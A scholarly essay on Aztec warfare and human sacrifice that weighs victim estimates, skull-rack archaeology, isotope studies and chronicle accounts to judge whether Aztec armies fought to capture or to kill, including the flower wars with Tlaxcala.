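Her estimate of 300 to 600 victims covers only the regular calendar. She thinks some wards of the city probably held sacrifices of their own, and that wars and special occasions added more. She estimates that the total was in the low thousands in a usual year around the time the Spaniards arrived, and between 1,000 and 20,000 at the peak in the later fifteenth century. Sahagún's informants also gave no number for the warriors who died at Tlacaxipehualiztli, so a count based on their account is least reliable for the victims who matter most to the argument about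 captives.

Her higher estimate is also weakly supported. She notes that it agrees with Cook, who divided Tapia's 136,000 skulls by the 32 years between the temple's dedication and Tapia's visit and got 4,250 a year. Using Ortiz de Montellano's figure of 60,000 skulls lowers the result to 1,875, and it would be lower still if the rack was older than the temple's last enlargement. An estimate in the low thousands is an informed guess. Martin's estimate of a few hundred is better documented, but it is right only if the written calendar includes nearly every sacrifice in the city.

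### The bones

Archaeologists have found far fewer victims than the chroniclers described. Martin cites a count by the bioarchaeologist Ximena Chávez Balderas of 142 victims found in excavations beneath Mexico City between 1948 and 2011. In 2015, a team from INAH, Mexico's National Institute of Anthropology and History, began digging behind the cathedral and found the great skull rack. According to UNAM Global, a site of Mexico's national university, the team first found hundreds of skull fragments and recognised the rack from its post holes.

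INAH's page *Huei Tzompantli* describes the north-east end of a low platform that may have measured 36 to 40 metres by 12 to 14. Its two known building phases date from 1486 to 1521. A round structure of skulls set in lime and clay stood at the northern end. El Español's *Ayuso reta a Sheinbaum a decir por qué no abre al público* (2026) identifies it with one of Tapia's two towers. The building Tapia described was therefore real, though he may have miscounted the skulls.

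The count of skulls has risen as work has continued. Martin used 445, from a 2017 article. In 2020, Mexico News Daily reported that INAH had added 119 to an earlier 484, bringing the total to 603. INAH's last exact figure is 655, in *Cráneos de mujeres en el Huei Tzompantli de Tenochtitlan* (2023). The Mexican press still gave "more than 650" in May 2026, for example in El Financiero's *¿Qué es el Huei Tzompantli y por qué Díaz Ayuso cuestionó a* (2026). The newest number, 665, appears in ovr.news' *Mexico City's Huei Tzompantli Housed Skulls* (2026), but this is an automated summary of a newspaper report, and the number may be an error for 655.

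Martin concludes from such finds that the Mexica sacrificed "hundreds, not tens of thousands". The bones do not support the figure of 136,000, but the team exposed only one end of the platform and one tower, which was probably once taller. Post holes in the floor lie about 80 centimetres apart, so a single line of posts along a 36-metre platform would have had some 45 gaps. At Tapia's figure of five skulls per gap, ten levels would have held more than 2,000 skulls. INAH's *A 10 años del hallazgo del Huei Tzompantli de Tenochtitlan* (2025) reports that most of the skulls in the tower had hung on the rack first, so the priests did take skulls down and reuse them. The count of 655 is a minimum, and a total in the thousands over 35 years would not be surprising given the size of the platform.

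Many of the dead were women and children. In INAH's 2023 figures, 60 per cent of the skulls are male, 38 per cent are female and 2 per cent are those of infants. In the smaller sample of 214 that specialists have cleaned and examined closely, 46.3 per cent are male, 37.4 per cent are female and the rest are too young or too incomplete to sex. Martin argues that women and children are unlikely to have been captured in battle, so the temples needed fewer captured warriors than the total number of victims. He also describes merchants buying slaves at markets such as Azcapotzalco, ritually bathing them and offering them for sacrifice.

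A woman's skull could still belong to a prisoner of war. Martin himself cites Durán's account that armies brought back women and children along with warriors from the campaigns new rulers fought to mark their accession. But soldiers could have seized these people in a fallen town without sparing an armed opponent, and only prisoners taken in combat matter to the captive argument. The men on the rack could have been warriors, since nearly all the adults were healthy and averaged between 25 and 35, but this does not show how many of the men were captured while fighting.

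Oxygen isotopes can help show where the victims had lived, because their proportions in drinking water vary by region and the body builds that oxygen into bone and teeth. Enamel forms in childhood and doesn't change afterward, while bone renews itself and reflects later years. In a preliminary paper, *Where did the Sacrificial Subjects Live?*, Moreiras Reynaga, Millaire and Longstaffe (2017) set out to test whether victims had spent their last years in the Valley of Mexico or had come from distant provinces, using burials from an ordinary residential site at nearby Ecatepec for comparison.

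The full study, *Residential patterns of Mexica human sacrifices at Mexico-Tenochtitlan and Mexico-Tlatelolco* (Moreiras Reynaga, Millaire and colleagues, 2021), covered 36 people from the Templo Mayor and 24 from a temple in Tlatelolco. Martin reports that about half of the first group and almost all of the second had lived in the valley for ten years or more. He reasons that priests killed captured warriors soon after a campaign, so people who had lived there that long were probably slaves.

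The Tlatelolco results provide little evidence about warriors either way, because most of the victims excavated at that temple were young children, and no one thinks they were captured in combat. The Templo Mayor group is more useful, but half of its members had not been long-term residents and could have been prisoners of war. Some of the residents could have been too. Chalco, at the southern end of the valley, fought the Mexica for years in the mid-fifteenth century, and a captive from there might look local to this test. Moreiras Reynaga and colleagues are more cautious than Martin. They conclude that the Mexica sacrificed people of diverse physical, social and geographic backgrounds.

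Better evidence may come from laboratory tests on the skull-rack victims. By August 2025 INAH had sent samples from 83 of them to the University of Georgia for isotope analysis. The samples come from first molars, which form in the first six years of life, so they should indicate where each person grew up. INAH also plans to send samples to a Max Planck institute in Germany for DNA work.

### What an army had to bring home

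Suppose that Tenochtitlan sent out fifty of the 400-man ward units, or 20,000 men, once a year, and that these men captured every victim. The table shows how many prisoners each unit would have needed to bring back, both for this army and for one of 50,000.

| Estimate of victims a year | Per unit of 400, army of 20,000 | Per unit of 400, army of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 (Martin, top of his range) | 6 | 2 or 3 |
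| 600 (Dodds Pennock, regular calendar only) | 12 | 5 |
| 2,500 (an example of her "low thousands") | 50 | 20 |
| 4,250 (Cook, from Tapia's skulls) | 85 | 34 |
| 20,000 (top of her range for the peak years) | 400 | 160 |

These figures are too high to the extent that the victims included slaves and local children. Some prisoners also reached the capital as tribute. The Codex Mendoza lists only one province, Tepeacac, as owing them, although Durán thought subject cities sent them routinely. On the other hand, the allied contingents had their own temples at home, so not all of their captives would have gone to Tenochtitlan.

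Martin's reasoning is sound if each unit needed only six or even twelve prisoners. An army that routed its enemy would have picked up that many among the wounded, the exhausted and the slow, and a ruler would not have needed to choose his wars or tactics with captives in mind. A victorious army that took a town could still have captured fifty per unit, or one prisoner for every eight men, but a ruler would have noticed a year without a good campaign. The Mexica would have had to organise war around taking people alive only if they needed 20,000 victims a year, or one captive for every one to three soldiers. The evidence for such numbers in an ordinary year is very poor, which counts heavily against Vaillant's picture of war as a hunt for victims and against the strong form of Conrad and Demarest's theory, in which the need for captives drove the empire to expand.

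It is much weaker against Prescott or Clendinnen, whose arguments concern what a soldier did when he had an enemy within reach. The number of captives the temples needed did not limit how many young men wanted to take one. If 2,000 of an army's 20,000 men still wore the lock of hair, those 2,000 had reason to look for a prisoner, whether the priests could use 300 or 3,000.

Low numbers may have increased the competition. If an army of 20,000 brought home 300 captives a year, the average soldier would have taken about a third of a captive in twenty campaigns. Six men could share each captive, so most youths might eventually lose the lock, but a man with four captives of his own would have been rare enough to merit a jaguar suit and a seat among the veterans. But the armies may have taken more captives than the priests killed.

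Martin acknowledges that individual warriors could have fought for captives regardless of what the empire wanted. But he argues that they would then have carried weapons better suited to disabling than to killing, and that the chroniclers would have reported fewer battlefield deaths.

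## Whether Aztec armies fought to capture or to kill

In the chronicles of the wars before 1519, Aztec armies kill a great many people. Isaac reviewed these accounts ruler by ruler in 1983, from the founding of the empire in 1428 to the arrival of the Spaniards. He concluded that the Aztecs fought much like other states, killing heavily on the battlefield and massacring civilians to prevent further resistance. He left the flower wars against Tlaxcala and its neighbours for a separate article, so his survey tests the first premise of the captive argument only for the ordinary wars that built the empire.

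Isaac took most of his evidence from Durán, Tezozomoc and the Codex Ramírez, an anonymous history told from Tenochtitlan's point of view. Where he could, he compared them with writers who sided with other cities, mainly Ixtlilxochitl for Texcoco and Chimalpahin for Chalco.

### Wars of slaughter

The earliest case is the war of 1428, in which Tenochtitlan and Texcoco overthrew Azcapotzalco, the city that had dominated them for a century. According to the Codex Ramírez, the Mexica burned the city, killed men, women and children without pity, and hunted down those who fled to the mountains. Ixtlilxochitl gives Texcoco more of the credit, but he also describes 115 days of war, many deaths on both sides and a ruined city.

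The Codex Ramírez must exaggerate the killing at Azcapotzalco, since a good number of the city's people evidently survived. Their ruler escaped to Coyoacan and soon asked them to fight again. In Durán's account they refused bitterly, because they did not want to see their streets covered once more with blood, entrails and severed limbs. They remembered the killing but did not complain of relatives led away to the temples.

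Some of the harshest orders date from the last two reigns before the Spaniards came. Tezozomoc says that Ahuitzotl, who ruled from 1486 to 1502, told his army to bring back half of the men of Oztoman, in what is now Guerrero, for sacrifice and to kill everyone else. In Durán's version the soldiers killed everyone but the children, and the victors shared out 40,200 boys and girls among the cities around the capital. That is exactly half of the 80,400 victims he gives for the dedication of the Great Temple, so, like that figure, it is probably not a real count. Both writers add that settlers from the Valley of Mexico moved into the empty town. If they did, the Aztecs had killed or driven out most of its inhabitants.

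Under Moctezuma II, the ruler who later received Cortés, the army marched on Tototepec in Oaxaca after some Aztec traders or envoys were killed. According to Tezozomoc, the soldiers were ordered to spare only children. They stormed the fortifications at night, and by nine in the morning they had taken 600 captives and apparently killed everyone else over the age of eight.

If anything like this happened, Soustelle was wrong to say that the Aztecs did not try to make enemies yield by massacring the population. But a massacre in a captured town is weak evidence of how warriors fought other warriors, since men who killed townspeople might still have tried to take enemy soldiers alive. Only some of Isaac's cases clearly involve killing in combat. At Xochimilco, about 1430, the defenders fell back when they saw the battlefield filled with their own dead. In one of the battles with Chalco, Durán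 describes both sides as "slaying men right and left".

The Aztecs themselves suffered the largest losses in the survey when they invaded Michoacan, the powerful kingdom to the west, in 1478. Durán says that they sent 24,000 men against 40,000 and that 3,100 came back, a loss of 87 per cent. Tezozomoc gives 32,200 against 50,000, with 400 survivors, a loss of 99 per cent. Isaac argues from the wording of both accounts that most of these men died in battle, not later as sacrifices.

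Michoacan's soldiers did this killing, so the defeat is poor evidence of how the Aztecs fought. It is better evidence that the Aztecs had faced an enemy who fought to kill before 1519. Michoacan had destroyed an entire Aztec army forty-one years earlier, and the chroniclers of Tenochtitlan remembered it.

### Orders to take prisoners

Isaac also reports two wars in which rulers told their soldiers to take the enemy alive. In one, the long war with Chalco, Moctezuma I had vowed to dedicate a new temple of Huitzilopochtli with Chalca blood, and he ordered his men to bring back prisoners. Durán says they took 500, and Tezozomoc says 200. But Durán writes that they also killed many Chalca warriors, and he praises killing and capturing in the same sentence, as though either proved a man's courage.

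The order in the war against Matlatzinco, west of the capital, went further. According to Durán, Axayacatl, who came to the throne in 1469, wanted no Matlatzinca killed in battle because he meant to redden his temple with their blood. Tezozomoc gives a milder order, "not to kill many". Isaac calls this one of the very few battles he knows of in which the stated aim was to limit the killing.

Both orders were tied to a ceremony, since this campaign marked Axayacatl's accession. Martin maintains that the Mexica made no special effort to take extra prisoners even in these inaugural wars, but Durán's account of Matlatzinco contradicts him. The Mexica chose the target for strategic reasons, however, rather than to meet the need for victims. Axayacatl's chief adviser, Tlacaelel, wanted the province conquered because he feared that its people would ally with Michoacan. Isaac also cites the anthropologist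 Frances Berdan, who pointed out that carrying off a province's warriors to be sacrificed weakens it as effectively as killing them in battle.

The next ruler, Tizoc, fared badly in his inaugural war, a 1481 attack on Metztitlan, north-east of the capital. His army was full of boys, and Isaac suspects that the veterans they needed had died in Michoacan. Tezozomoc describes recruits cowering and weeping until the generals placed a few experienced men among them. They then took forty prisoners. The generals announced that the army had "achieved the objective" and quickly withdrew, having lost 300 men.

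Isaac reads this as an excuse for a defeat, and it surely was one. But the generals' excuse was plausible, because the Codex Ramírez says that inaugural wars were fought only to bring back captives. Nobody at home seems to have accepted that forty captives made up for failing to conquer the place. The army returned in disgrace, the Mexica enthroned Tizoc reluctantly, and five years later he was, in the chronicle's phrase, "helped to die".

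The chroniclers report very different orders from one campaign to another. The table gives six of those in Isaac's survey.

| Campaign | Reported order | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Chalco, mid-fifteenth century | Take prisoners alive (Durán) | Many dead, with 500 captives (Durán) or 200 (Tezozomoc) |
| Matlatzinco, after 1469 | Kill nobody (Durán) or not many (Tezozomoc) | So many captives that Durán declined to give a number |
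| Oztoman, 1486–1502 | Kill everyone except half of the men (Tezozomoc) | Everyone dead except the children (Durán) |
| A town on the eastern Gulf slopes, 1486–1502 | Take no prisoners (Tezozomoc) | Soldiers killed their captives on the spot once the town gave in |
| Tototepec, after 1502 | Spare only children (Tezozomoc) | 600 captives, nearly everyone else dead (Tezozomoc) |
| Tlachquiauco, after 1502 | Kill half of the fighting men and capture half (Tezozomoc) | Half of the people dead |

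If the chroniclers are even roughly right, Aztec rulers decided how many enemies to spare according to what they wanted from a particular war, rather than by a fixed norm of restraint. An army that killed its captives beside a surrendered town, for instance, was not saving them for sacrifice in the temples. This suggests that the sacred obligation Clendinnen describes was more flexible than she thought, at least for the men who gave the orders.

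### How far to trust the chronicles

The Codex Ramírez belongs to the same family of texts as Durán and Tezozomoc, so Isaac's three main sources probably derive from one lost history. Their agreement therefore adds little evidence, and they often disagree about details. Durán says that when Tenochtitlan subdued neighbouring Tlatelolco in 1473, the victors spared nobody and stole everything, down to the plates and bowls. Tezozomoc describes a decisive victory without total destruction or looting. Durán says that in a later war in Oaxaca, Moctezuma II condemned people over fifty, whom he blamed for stirring up rebellion, while Tezozomoc says he condemned everyone over eight. In each case, at least one writer altered the story or had a different version of it.

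Tezozomoc also describes campaign after campaign in the same terms. He lists the dead as old men, old women, young men, boys, girls and infants. Streams run with blood, and soldiers slip on it. The survivors are a conventional fraction of the population, such as a quarter or a sixth. He had reason to make his royal ancestors terrifying, and historians cannot estimate the number of dead from phrases like these.

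Other sources provide a little support. Torquemada reports large numbers of battlefield deaths in a war with Coaixtlahuaca, in Oaxaca, but he wrote later and may have used the same traditions. He also gives one of the few modest figures, 140 prisoners from a major engagement at the town of Nopallan, in a campaign where the Aztecs lost twenty officers. Chimalpahin, writing from the losing side, dates the start of the war with Chalco to 1446 and Chalco's final defeat to 1465. He says some 16,000 people then fled to Huexotzinco.

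The noble families of Tenochtitlan remembered their ancestors' wars as mass slaughters and took pride in them. Even if most of the dead are imaginary, they did not regard killing an enemy as a failure to capture him, so their stories still count against the older view of Canseco and Soustelle.

### What rulers wanted and what soldiers wanted

Isaac thought an ordinary soldier "doubtless" saw war mainly as a chance to take a prisoner, because taking captives was practically a commoner's only way into the nobility. But the rulers who planned the wars wanted submission, land and tribute. They often let a city submit without a fight, which brought them no prisoners. In Isaac's view, they usually treated captives as a secondary gain, and many of their orders went against what their soldiers wanted.

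This distinction splits the first premise into a claim about why the Aztec state went to war and a claim about what its warriors wanted. Isaac's evidence is strong against the claim that the state went to war to supply its temples. It is much weaker against Prescott and Clendinnen, because Isaac agrees with them about what the ordinary warrior wanted. The low estimates of victims are also much weaker evidence against them.

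What the soldiers did therefore depended on how well their commanders could control them. The chronicles give better evidence of this for looting, where the same conflict of interest arose. Aztec commanders could restrain their men, but not always. At Xochimilco they forbade looting and the troops obeyed, but the troops complained so much that each man received a plot of land 330 yards long as compensation. At Tototepec many soldiers wandered off to rob the neighbouring villages, and it took the whole day to gather them again.

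The campaign on the Gulf slopes suggests that the same was true of captives. Tezozomoc says that the army had orders to take no prisoners, yet the soldiers had prisoners to kill when the fighting stopped, so some of them had gone on seizing people. Isaac cites the episode as proof that the rulers did not need captives. It is good evidence of that, and also the best evidence in his survey that the soldiers' habit of taking captives was hard to break.

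Capturing and killing did not always conflict. Tezozomoc writes that at Coaixtlahuaca the Aztecs took many prisoners "and a great many that they did not want, they killed". An army could win by killing, pick its captives from the beaten enemy and then kill the rest. Rulers and soldiers would both have been content with that. The wish for captives could have made the army lose a battle only if men tried to seize opponents before the enemy had broken.

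### Weapons and tactics

Martin argued that neither the weapons nor the tactics of Aztec soldiers were suited to fighting mainly for captives.

Clendinnen and Thomas described Aztec weapons as designed to wound. Martin disputes this, citing a test of the obsidian-edged *macuahuitl* that the archaeologist Marco Cervera Obregón published in 2006. Cervera struck a pig carcass with a replica and found that it cut flesh very effectively but could not cut through bone, so Spanish stories of men sliced in half are probably exaggerated. Martin adds that the weapon grew larger over the centuries, which he takes as a sign that its makers wanted to kill.

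The test doesn't settle the matter, because a deep cut to the neck or thigh can kill a man without touching bone, and a shallower one can leave him alive but unable to run. González Rizo (2024), in *La variante tonalteca del macuahuitl durante el Posclásico tardío*, notes that obsidian splinters left in the wound caused infections. He thinks fighters probably aimed at the arms and legs because armour often protected the torso. So a warrior aiming for the limbs may only have been avoiding the armour, but he would also have inflicted the wounds most useful to a captor.

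González Rizo built three replicas of a variant from Tonalá, in western Mexico. The pointed tip splintered too easily for stabbing. The largest replica, at 101 centimetres and 1.1 kilograms, needed two hands, so its user had to fight without a shield and had no hand free to grab an opponent. The lack of a free hand supports Martin for the large weapons, but not for the one-handed version.

In *Aclaraciones historiográficas sobre el artículo* (2009), Cervera Obregón objected to another researcher's conclusion, from a replica study, that Mesoamerican weapons were made to wound and not to kill, but he left his reasons for another occasion. In *Mexica War* (2016), he still listed warfare among the aspects of Mexica life that scholars had not adequately addressed. Conclusions drawn from a few blows to an animal carcass therefore call for caution.

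Martin's argument about missiles is stronger. An *atlatl* dart penetrates 60 per cent deeper than one thrown by hand, and slingstones could hurt even a man in metal armour. Nobody can aim such weapons to disable without killing. An army might have used them to break up the enemy before its warriors closed in to take prisoners, so they do not rule out capture. But the elite, who had the most honour to protect, favoured the *atlatl*. That is odd if killing from a distance brought a warrior no honour, as Clendinnen argued.

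According to Martin, Aztec generals tried to break the enemy with missiles and massed charges, or to outflank him. Whole units fought for short spells and then gave way to fresh ones. Martin thinks these tactics made it hard to take captives. The massed charge probably did, but rotation could have helped a captor, who had to leave the line anyway to take his prisoner to the rear. The historian Nigel Davies, whom Martin cites, concluded that groups of warriors probably took prisoners together. That fits the rule that up to six men could share a captive.

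Martin also says that raids, night attacks and attacks on civilians, the obvious ways to collect prisoners, were not a core part of Aztec strategy. That claim is hard to reconcile with Isaac's survey, which he uses to show that Aztec battles were bloody. In Tezozomoc's account, the army storms Tototepec at night, and civilians suffer in one campaign after another. If Martin accepts these stories as evidence of killing, he also has to account for the attacks on civilians in them.

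Novices joined the fighting only once the enemy was fleeing, so Martin thinks capture may have been a goal for them alone. If most prisoners were already fleeing when they were caught, the wish for captives would seldom have interfered with winning.

But some of Martin's own evidence points to captures earlier in the fight. Durán says that warriors often preferred being torn to pieces to being captured, which implies that enemies were trying to seize them while they still resisted. Martin also retells the story of Tlacahuepan, a brother of Moctezuma II, who killed fifty men of Huexotzinco after they surrounded him. Martin takes it as proof that the Mexica admired killing, which they clearly did, but in the same story the Huexotzinca finally take Tlacahuepan alive. If they had been trying to capture him from the start, they accepted heavy losses for one famous prisoner. The number is no doubt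 invented, but whoever told the story expected listeners to believe it.

### Battle pictures with few captives

Indigenous artists left many pictures of fighting, but Martin finds very few prisoners in them. The Florentine Codex's book on the conquest illustrates several street battles, but captives are almost absent apart from four panels on the later part of the war. The *Lienzo de Tlaxcala*, a Tlaxcalan history painted on cloth, has dozens of battle scenes but hardly any clear images of men taking prisoners. The *Lienzo de Quauhquechollan*, also a painted cloth, rarely shows captives, and only those of high rank. Corpses are common in these works, and some are dismembered. Martin reasons that cities wanting to glorify their victories would have shown captives if captives had mattered.

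All three works date from after the conquest, and their painters may have left out prisoners because prisoners suggested human sacrifice. Martin thinks this unlikely, since Aztec artists kept depicting the old rituals in other manuscripts and many of these pictures were not meant for Spaniards. This argument is reasonable for the Florentine Codex but weaker for the Tlaxcalans, who wanted to be remembered as loyal allies of a Christian army.

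The bigger difficulty is that the pictures show wars fought after the Spaniards arrived. The Florentine Codex and the *Lienzo de Tlaxcala* depict the war of 1519–1521, and the *Lienzo de Quauhquechollan* depicts the invasion of Guatemala that followed, in which the Quauhquecholteca fought as allies of the Spaniards. They cannot show how Aztec armies fought in 1450 or 1500, though they might show that people had stopped taking captives by the time of these wars, which would count against the second premise.

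Battle scenes may also lack captives because of what the pictures were for. The Codex Mendoza uses captives to show a warrior's rank, whereas artists illustrating a particular battle filled the scene with the dead. Both conventions make sense if Aztec battles killed many people and warriors earned honour by bringing back captives.

### Religion as a reason for war

Isaac and Martin both separate the economic aims of Aztec war from its religious side and treat the economic aims as the real ones. *A warlike culture?* (Dodds Pennock 2022) argues that the Mexica could not have made this separation. It came out six days before Martin's article, so neither replies to the other. Dodds Pennock was answering the historian Ross Hassig, who had described religious explanations of Aztec war as justifications added after the fact, and others who looked for a material cause behind the religious one.

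She describes how religion entered each stage of a campaign. Diviners consulted the calendar before a declaration of war. Priests marched with the army and carried the gods with them. Some also fought, and they too rose in rank according to how many captives they took. At home, a soldier's wife got up at midnight to sweep, bathe and bake small tortillas, and then went to the temple to pray for him. She brought the leg bones of his earlier captives and hung them from the beams, presumably to remind the gods of his service.

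Dodds Pennock accepts that rulers used religion for their own ends. In 1431 the ruler Itzcoatl destroyed the old records of Tenochtitlan and commissioned a new official history that put war at the centre of Mexica identity. She argues that religion also shaped what rulers wanted, and that no one went to war for religious reasons alone. When people made decisions, they saw tribute, conquest and debts to the gods as connected.

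Isaac and Dodds Pennock interpret some of the same acts differently. When a city fell, the victors burned its temple. Isaac lists this with the seizure of land and the slaughter of civilians, as the ordinary brutality of a conquering state. Dodds Pennock sees a transfer of sacred power, because the Mexica then carried the city's gods back to Tenochtitlan and kept them in a temple there. The fire could easily have served both purposes. Similarly, Isaac says the state maintained thousands of priests to reinforce soldiers' hopes of promotion. Dodds Pennock thinks the soldiers believed what the priests taught them, and there is little reason to doubt it.

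Her argument is a good objection to treating religion as a cover for greed. It does not show that armies preferred capture, since a ruler can believe that a war is sacred and still order his men to leave nobody alive. She claims separately that capturing opponents "seems to have been the prevailing approach to warfare in all contexts", though it was less common in sieges and pitched battles than in small fights. She cites Las Casas, who wrote in the 1550s, and the Jesuit José de Acosta, who wrote in 1590, neither of whom had seen an Aztec war. She does not discuss the massacres that Isaac collected. She also says that the Aztecs seldom destroyed cities on a large scale, which is hard to accept unless Durán and Tezozomoc invented much of the destruction they describe.

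## Flower wars and the idea of ritual battle

The flower war, or *xochiyaoyotl*, is the best evidence that the Aztecs habitually fought to capture. But the term is rare in the sources, as Declercq (2020) points out in *Siempre peleaban sin razón*, and the chroniclers who use it apply it to contests more than a century apart. Modern writers have often combined these contests into one institution with fixed rules.

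### Who reports which rule

Many of the formal rules in modern descriptions of flower wars come from Hassig's 1988 reconstruction, which Pedersen follows in *Xochiyaoyotl*, a thesis from Aalborg University. The two sides agreed on a day and met on sacred ground left empty between their territories. They opened the battle by burning a large pyre of paper and incense. The armies were smaller than in wars of conquest and included more nobles, and they fought hand to hand, without bows or slings. Pedersen thinks the warriors probably paired off in duels, but admits that nobody knows exactly how such a battle went.

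Ixtlilxochitl, a nobleman of Texcoco, describes a treaty under which the Triple Alliance would fight on a designated field at the start of each twenty-day month, against Tlaxcala first, then Huexotzinco, then Cholula, and nobody would try to take land. Juan Pomar, also of Texcoco, gives much the same account. In *The Aztec "Flowery War"* (1983), Isaac objects that no other chronicler mentions the monthly schedule or the rotation, and that the reports of particular battles match neither.

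Durán states the rule against killing most clearly, writing that in battles with these cities men tried to seize each other and not to kill. None of the chroniclers Isaac quotes supports the claim in some modern accounts that the two armies were equal in size, and Tezozomoc says that in one of the battles the enemy outnumbered the Aztecs twenty to one.

### The early contests with Chalco

The earliest flower wars were also the mildest. Hicks, in *"Flowery War" in Aztec History* (1979), relies mostly on Chimalpahin for them, a member of a ruling family of Chalco who wrote in the early seventeenth century from older pictures and oral traditions. Chimalpahin uses the term "flower war" for a quarrel of 1324 between two groups within Chalco. A mock battle at a temple ceremony got out of hand and people died. For the next eight years one group harassed the other, even putting chilli in the children's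 drinking water.

In 1376 the Mexica and the Chalca began a more orderly flower war. Each side released the nobles it captured, and the only deaths were among commoners. According to the Annals of Cuauhtitlan, the fighting "was like a game". After eight, twelve or forty years, depending on the source, it became what Chimalpahin calls an "angry war", and from then on each side sacrificed the nobles it captured.

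The sacrifices therefore took place in the angry war. During the flower war, a noble prisoner could expect to go home, and Hicks finds no mention of sacrificial victims. Vaillant was right that a flower war could be almost bloodless, but wrong, at least in this case, that its purpose was to supply the gods. Hicks suspects that the flower war ended because the Tepanecs of Azcapotzalco, whom the Mexica then served, decided to conquer Chalco. If so, the two sides showed restraint only while neither wanted to rule the other.

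### The wars with Tlaxcala and its neighbours

The flower wars that most historians have in mind began in the 1450s and continued until the Spaniards came. The Aztecs fought Huexotzinco, Tlaxcala and Cholula, three states across the mountains to the east that were usually allied. Hicks notes that the Mexica called these wars flowery and the Tlaxcalans did not.

Isaac found little detail about battles before 1500, but the chroniclers say a good deal about those of the next two decades. The table lists four of the main campaigns from that period, with his approximate dates.

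| Campaign | Reported fighting and losses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Atlixco, against Huexotzinco, 1503 | Tezozomoc: more than 40,000 dead, apparently counting both sides | Aztec rout |
| Huexotzinco, Tlaxcala and Cholula, 1506 | Aztec dead: 8,200 in Durán, 18,200 in Tezozomoc, 2,800 in Ixtlilxochitl | Indecisive |
| Tlaxcala, 1512 | Durán: twenty days of fighting | Stalemate until an emergency levy arrived; the Aztecs captured a famous general |
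| Tlaxcala and Huexotzinco, 1517 | Tezozomoc: half of Tenochtitlan's men dead, the other half captured | Aztec defeat |

These numbers are unreliable. Ixtlilxochitl's 2,800 looks like Durán's 8,200 with two digits reversed. But chroniclers writing from the viewpoint of Tenochtitlan's ruling house had little reason to invent its defeats. Diego Muñoz Camargo, the main sixteenth-century historian of Tlaxcala, also describes a great Aztec rout in what Isaac takes to be the battle of 1517.

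Both sides took many prisoners in these campaigns, and Isaac thinks the total for 1506 ran into the thousands. They seem to have killed many more. In one battle of the 1506 campaign, Tezozomoc counts 6,000 enemy dead and 400 captives. That is fifteen dead for every captive, or fourteen if he included the captives among the dead, and either ratio is very far from Durán's rule.

Declercq accepts that thousands died but argues that the wars were no longer flower wars by then. Ixtlilxochitl gives him some support. He reports that Nezahualpilli, the king of Texcoco, demanded an end to the old arrangement in 1510, and that Moctezuma II then warned Tlaxcala that Texcoco no longer wanted military exercise and victims but meant to devastate the whole province. Declercq may be right that a milder phase came first, since little is known about the fighting before 1500. But if no bloody battle counts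 as a flower war, no battle can be evidence against Durán's rule. Declercq's argument also makes flower wars less relevant to the Spanish conquest, because the rules would have lapsed about nine years before Cortés landed.

### Why Tlaxcala stayed independent

The historian Charles Gibson put the empire's population at about nine million in 1519. Estimates for Tlaxcala run from 150,000 to perhaps 500,000. Hicks thought it hard to believe that the Triple Alliance could not have beaten such small neighbours, and most explanations of the flower wars start from the natural suspicion that it was not really trying.

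The best-known explanation for the flower wars is that the Aztecs needed victims. Ixtlilxochitl traces the treaty to the famine of 1454, which followed four years of failed crops. The priests of Tenochtitlan wanted regular sacrifices to calm the gods and complained that captives from distant wars arrived weak. Xicotencatl, a lord of Tlaxcala, proposed regular battles between neighbours. Isaac finds it odd that a Tlaxcalan would invite a much stronger power to attack his own country. He suspects that the nobles of Texcoco made up the treaty to excuse their war on Tlaxcala and Huexotzinco, which had once sheltered their king from his enemies. Hicks adds that in Tezozomoc's account the Mexica responded to the famine by sacrificing albinos, dwarfs, hunchbacks and people with hydrocephalus, none of whom had been captured in war.

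Durán does not mention the famine. In his version, Moctezuma I worried about having enough victims when his new temple was finished. His adviser Tlacaelel proposed a nearby "marketplace", in Tlaxcala and the cities around it, where the army would buy victims with its own blood. Tlacaelel said the god would enjoy these people like bread hot from the oven but had no taste for distant barbarians. In Tezozomoc's account, however, much of Tlacaelel's advice concerns vassals, tribute, slaves and gold. At least one of the two chroniclers probably changed the emphasis of their common source. Conrad and Demarest nevertheless gave Tlacaelel a central part in their theory that sacrifice drove the empire. Low estimates of the number of victims, such as Martin's, already make that theory doubtful.

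Isaac's best test of the idea is Huexotzinco. Tlaxcala attacked it from about 1507 and burned its maize two years running. Around 1512 its starving people asked to join the empire. Moctezuma II took in large numbers of refugees, and their soldiers fought beside his against Tlaxcala in the next battle. A ruler who was keeping Huexotzinco as a source of victims would hardly have given it up so readily. The test is not conclusive, because he could still take victims from Tlaxcala and Cholula. But hostilities with Cholula had also stopped by about 1518, so the Aztecs were evidently willing to make peace with these enemies when it suited them.

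According to Andrés de Tapia, Moctezuma gave a different main reason. When Tapia asked why he had not finished off enemies he had surrounded, Moctezuma said he easily could, but then the young men would have nowhere nearby to train. He added that he also wanted people to sacrifice. Hicks thinks modern writers focused on the sacrifices and ignored the training. The empire had to keep putting down rebellions, so it needed experienced soldiers, and older boys at the city's schools went to war as part of their education.

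Isaac replies that an empire constantly at war had no shortage of practice. This is a little unfair, since Moctezuma's point was that other battlefields were far away. The losses are a stronger objection. Durán says that Moctezuma wept over the dead of 1503 and 1506, and that after the defeat of 1517 he stripped his officers of their insignia and privileges. Moctezuma was not treating those battles as exercises, although Durán himself says that the two sides fought only for practice.

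Hassig proposed a more strategic explanation. According to Declercq's summary, he saw flower wars as a way to train soldiers and contain difficult enemies with few resources while the main armies conquered elsewhere. The geography fits this well, because by 1519 imperial provinces bordered Tlaxcala and its neighbours on three sides. Muñoz Camargo says that the Aztecs had kept the Tlaxcalans shut in for more than sixty years. Some goods must have got through the blockade, since Cortés saw many of the supposedly missing luxuries in Tlaxcala's market. Even so, by 1518 Huexotzinco was exhausted and Cholula was leaning towards the Aztecs, and Isaac concedes that the region looked ready to fall. Tlaxcala's own attack had done much of the damage to Huexotzinco, however. The wars had also become demanding by then, if the Aztecs needed an emergency levy to get through the campaign of 1512.

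Other historians emphasise display. In *Las guerras floridas* (2009), Isabel Bueno Bravo asked whether the Aztecs had invented this kind of war and what they wanted from it. Declercq places her with Hassig among those who treat the wars partly as propaganda. Their best evidence is that the Aztecs secretly invited enemy rulers to ceremonies. Durán writes that Ahuitzotl had such rulers brought to his coronation in 1486 so that the wealth of Tenochtitlan would frighten them. But Ahuitzotl also invited the rulers of Michoacan and Metztitlan, whom the Aztecs fought in ordinary wars, so these visits were not limited to flower wars. They show how the Aztecs used ceremonies to intimidate, but they do little to explain the battles, and a wish to advertise strength does not explain the Aztec defeat at Atlixco.

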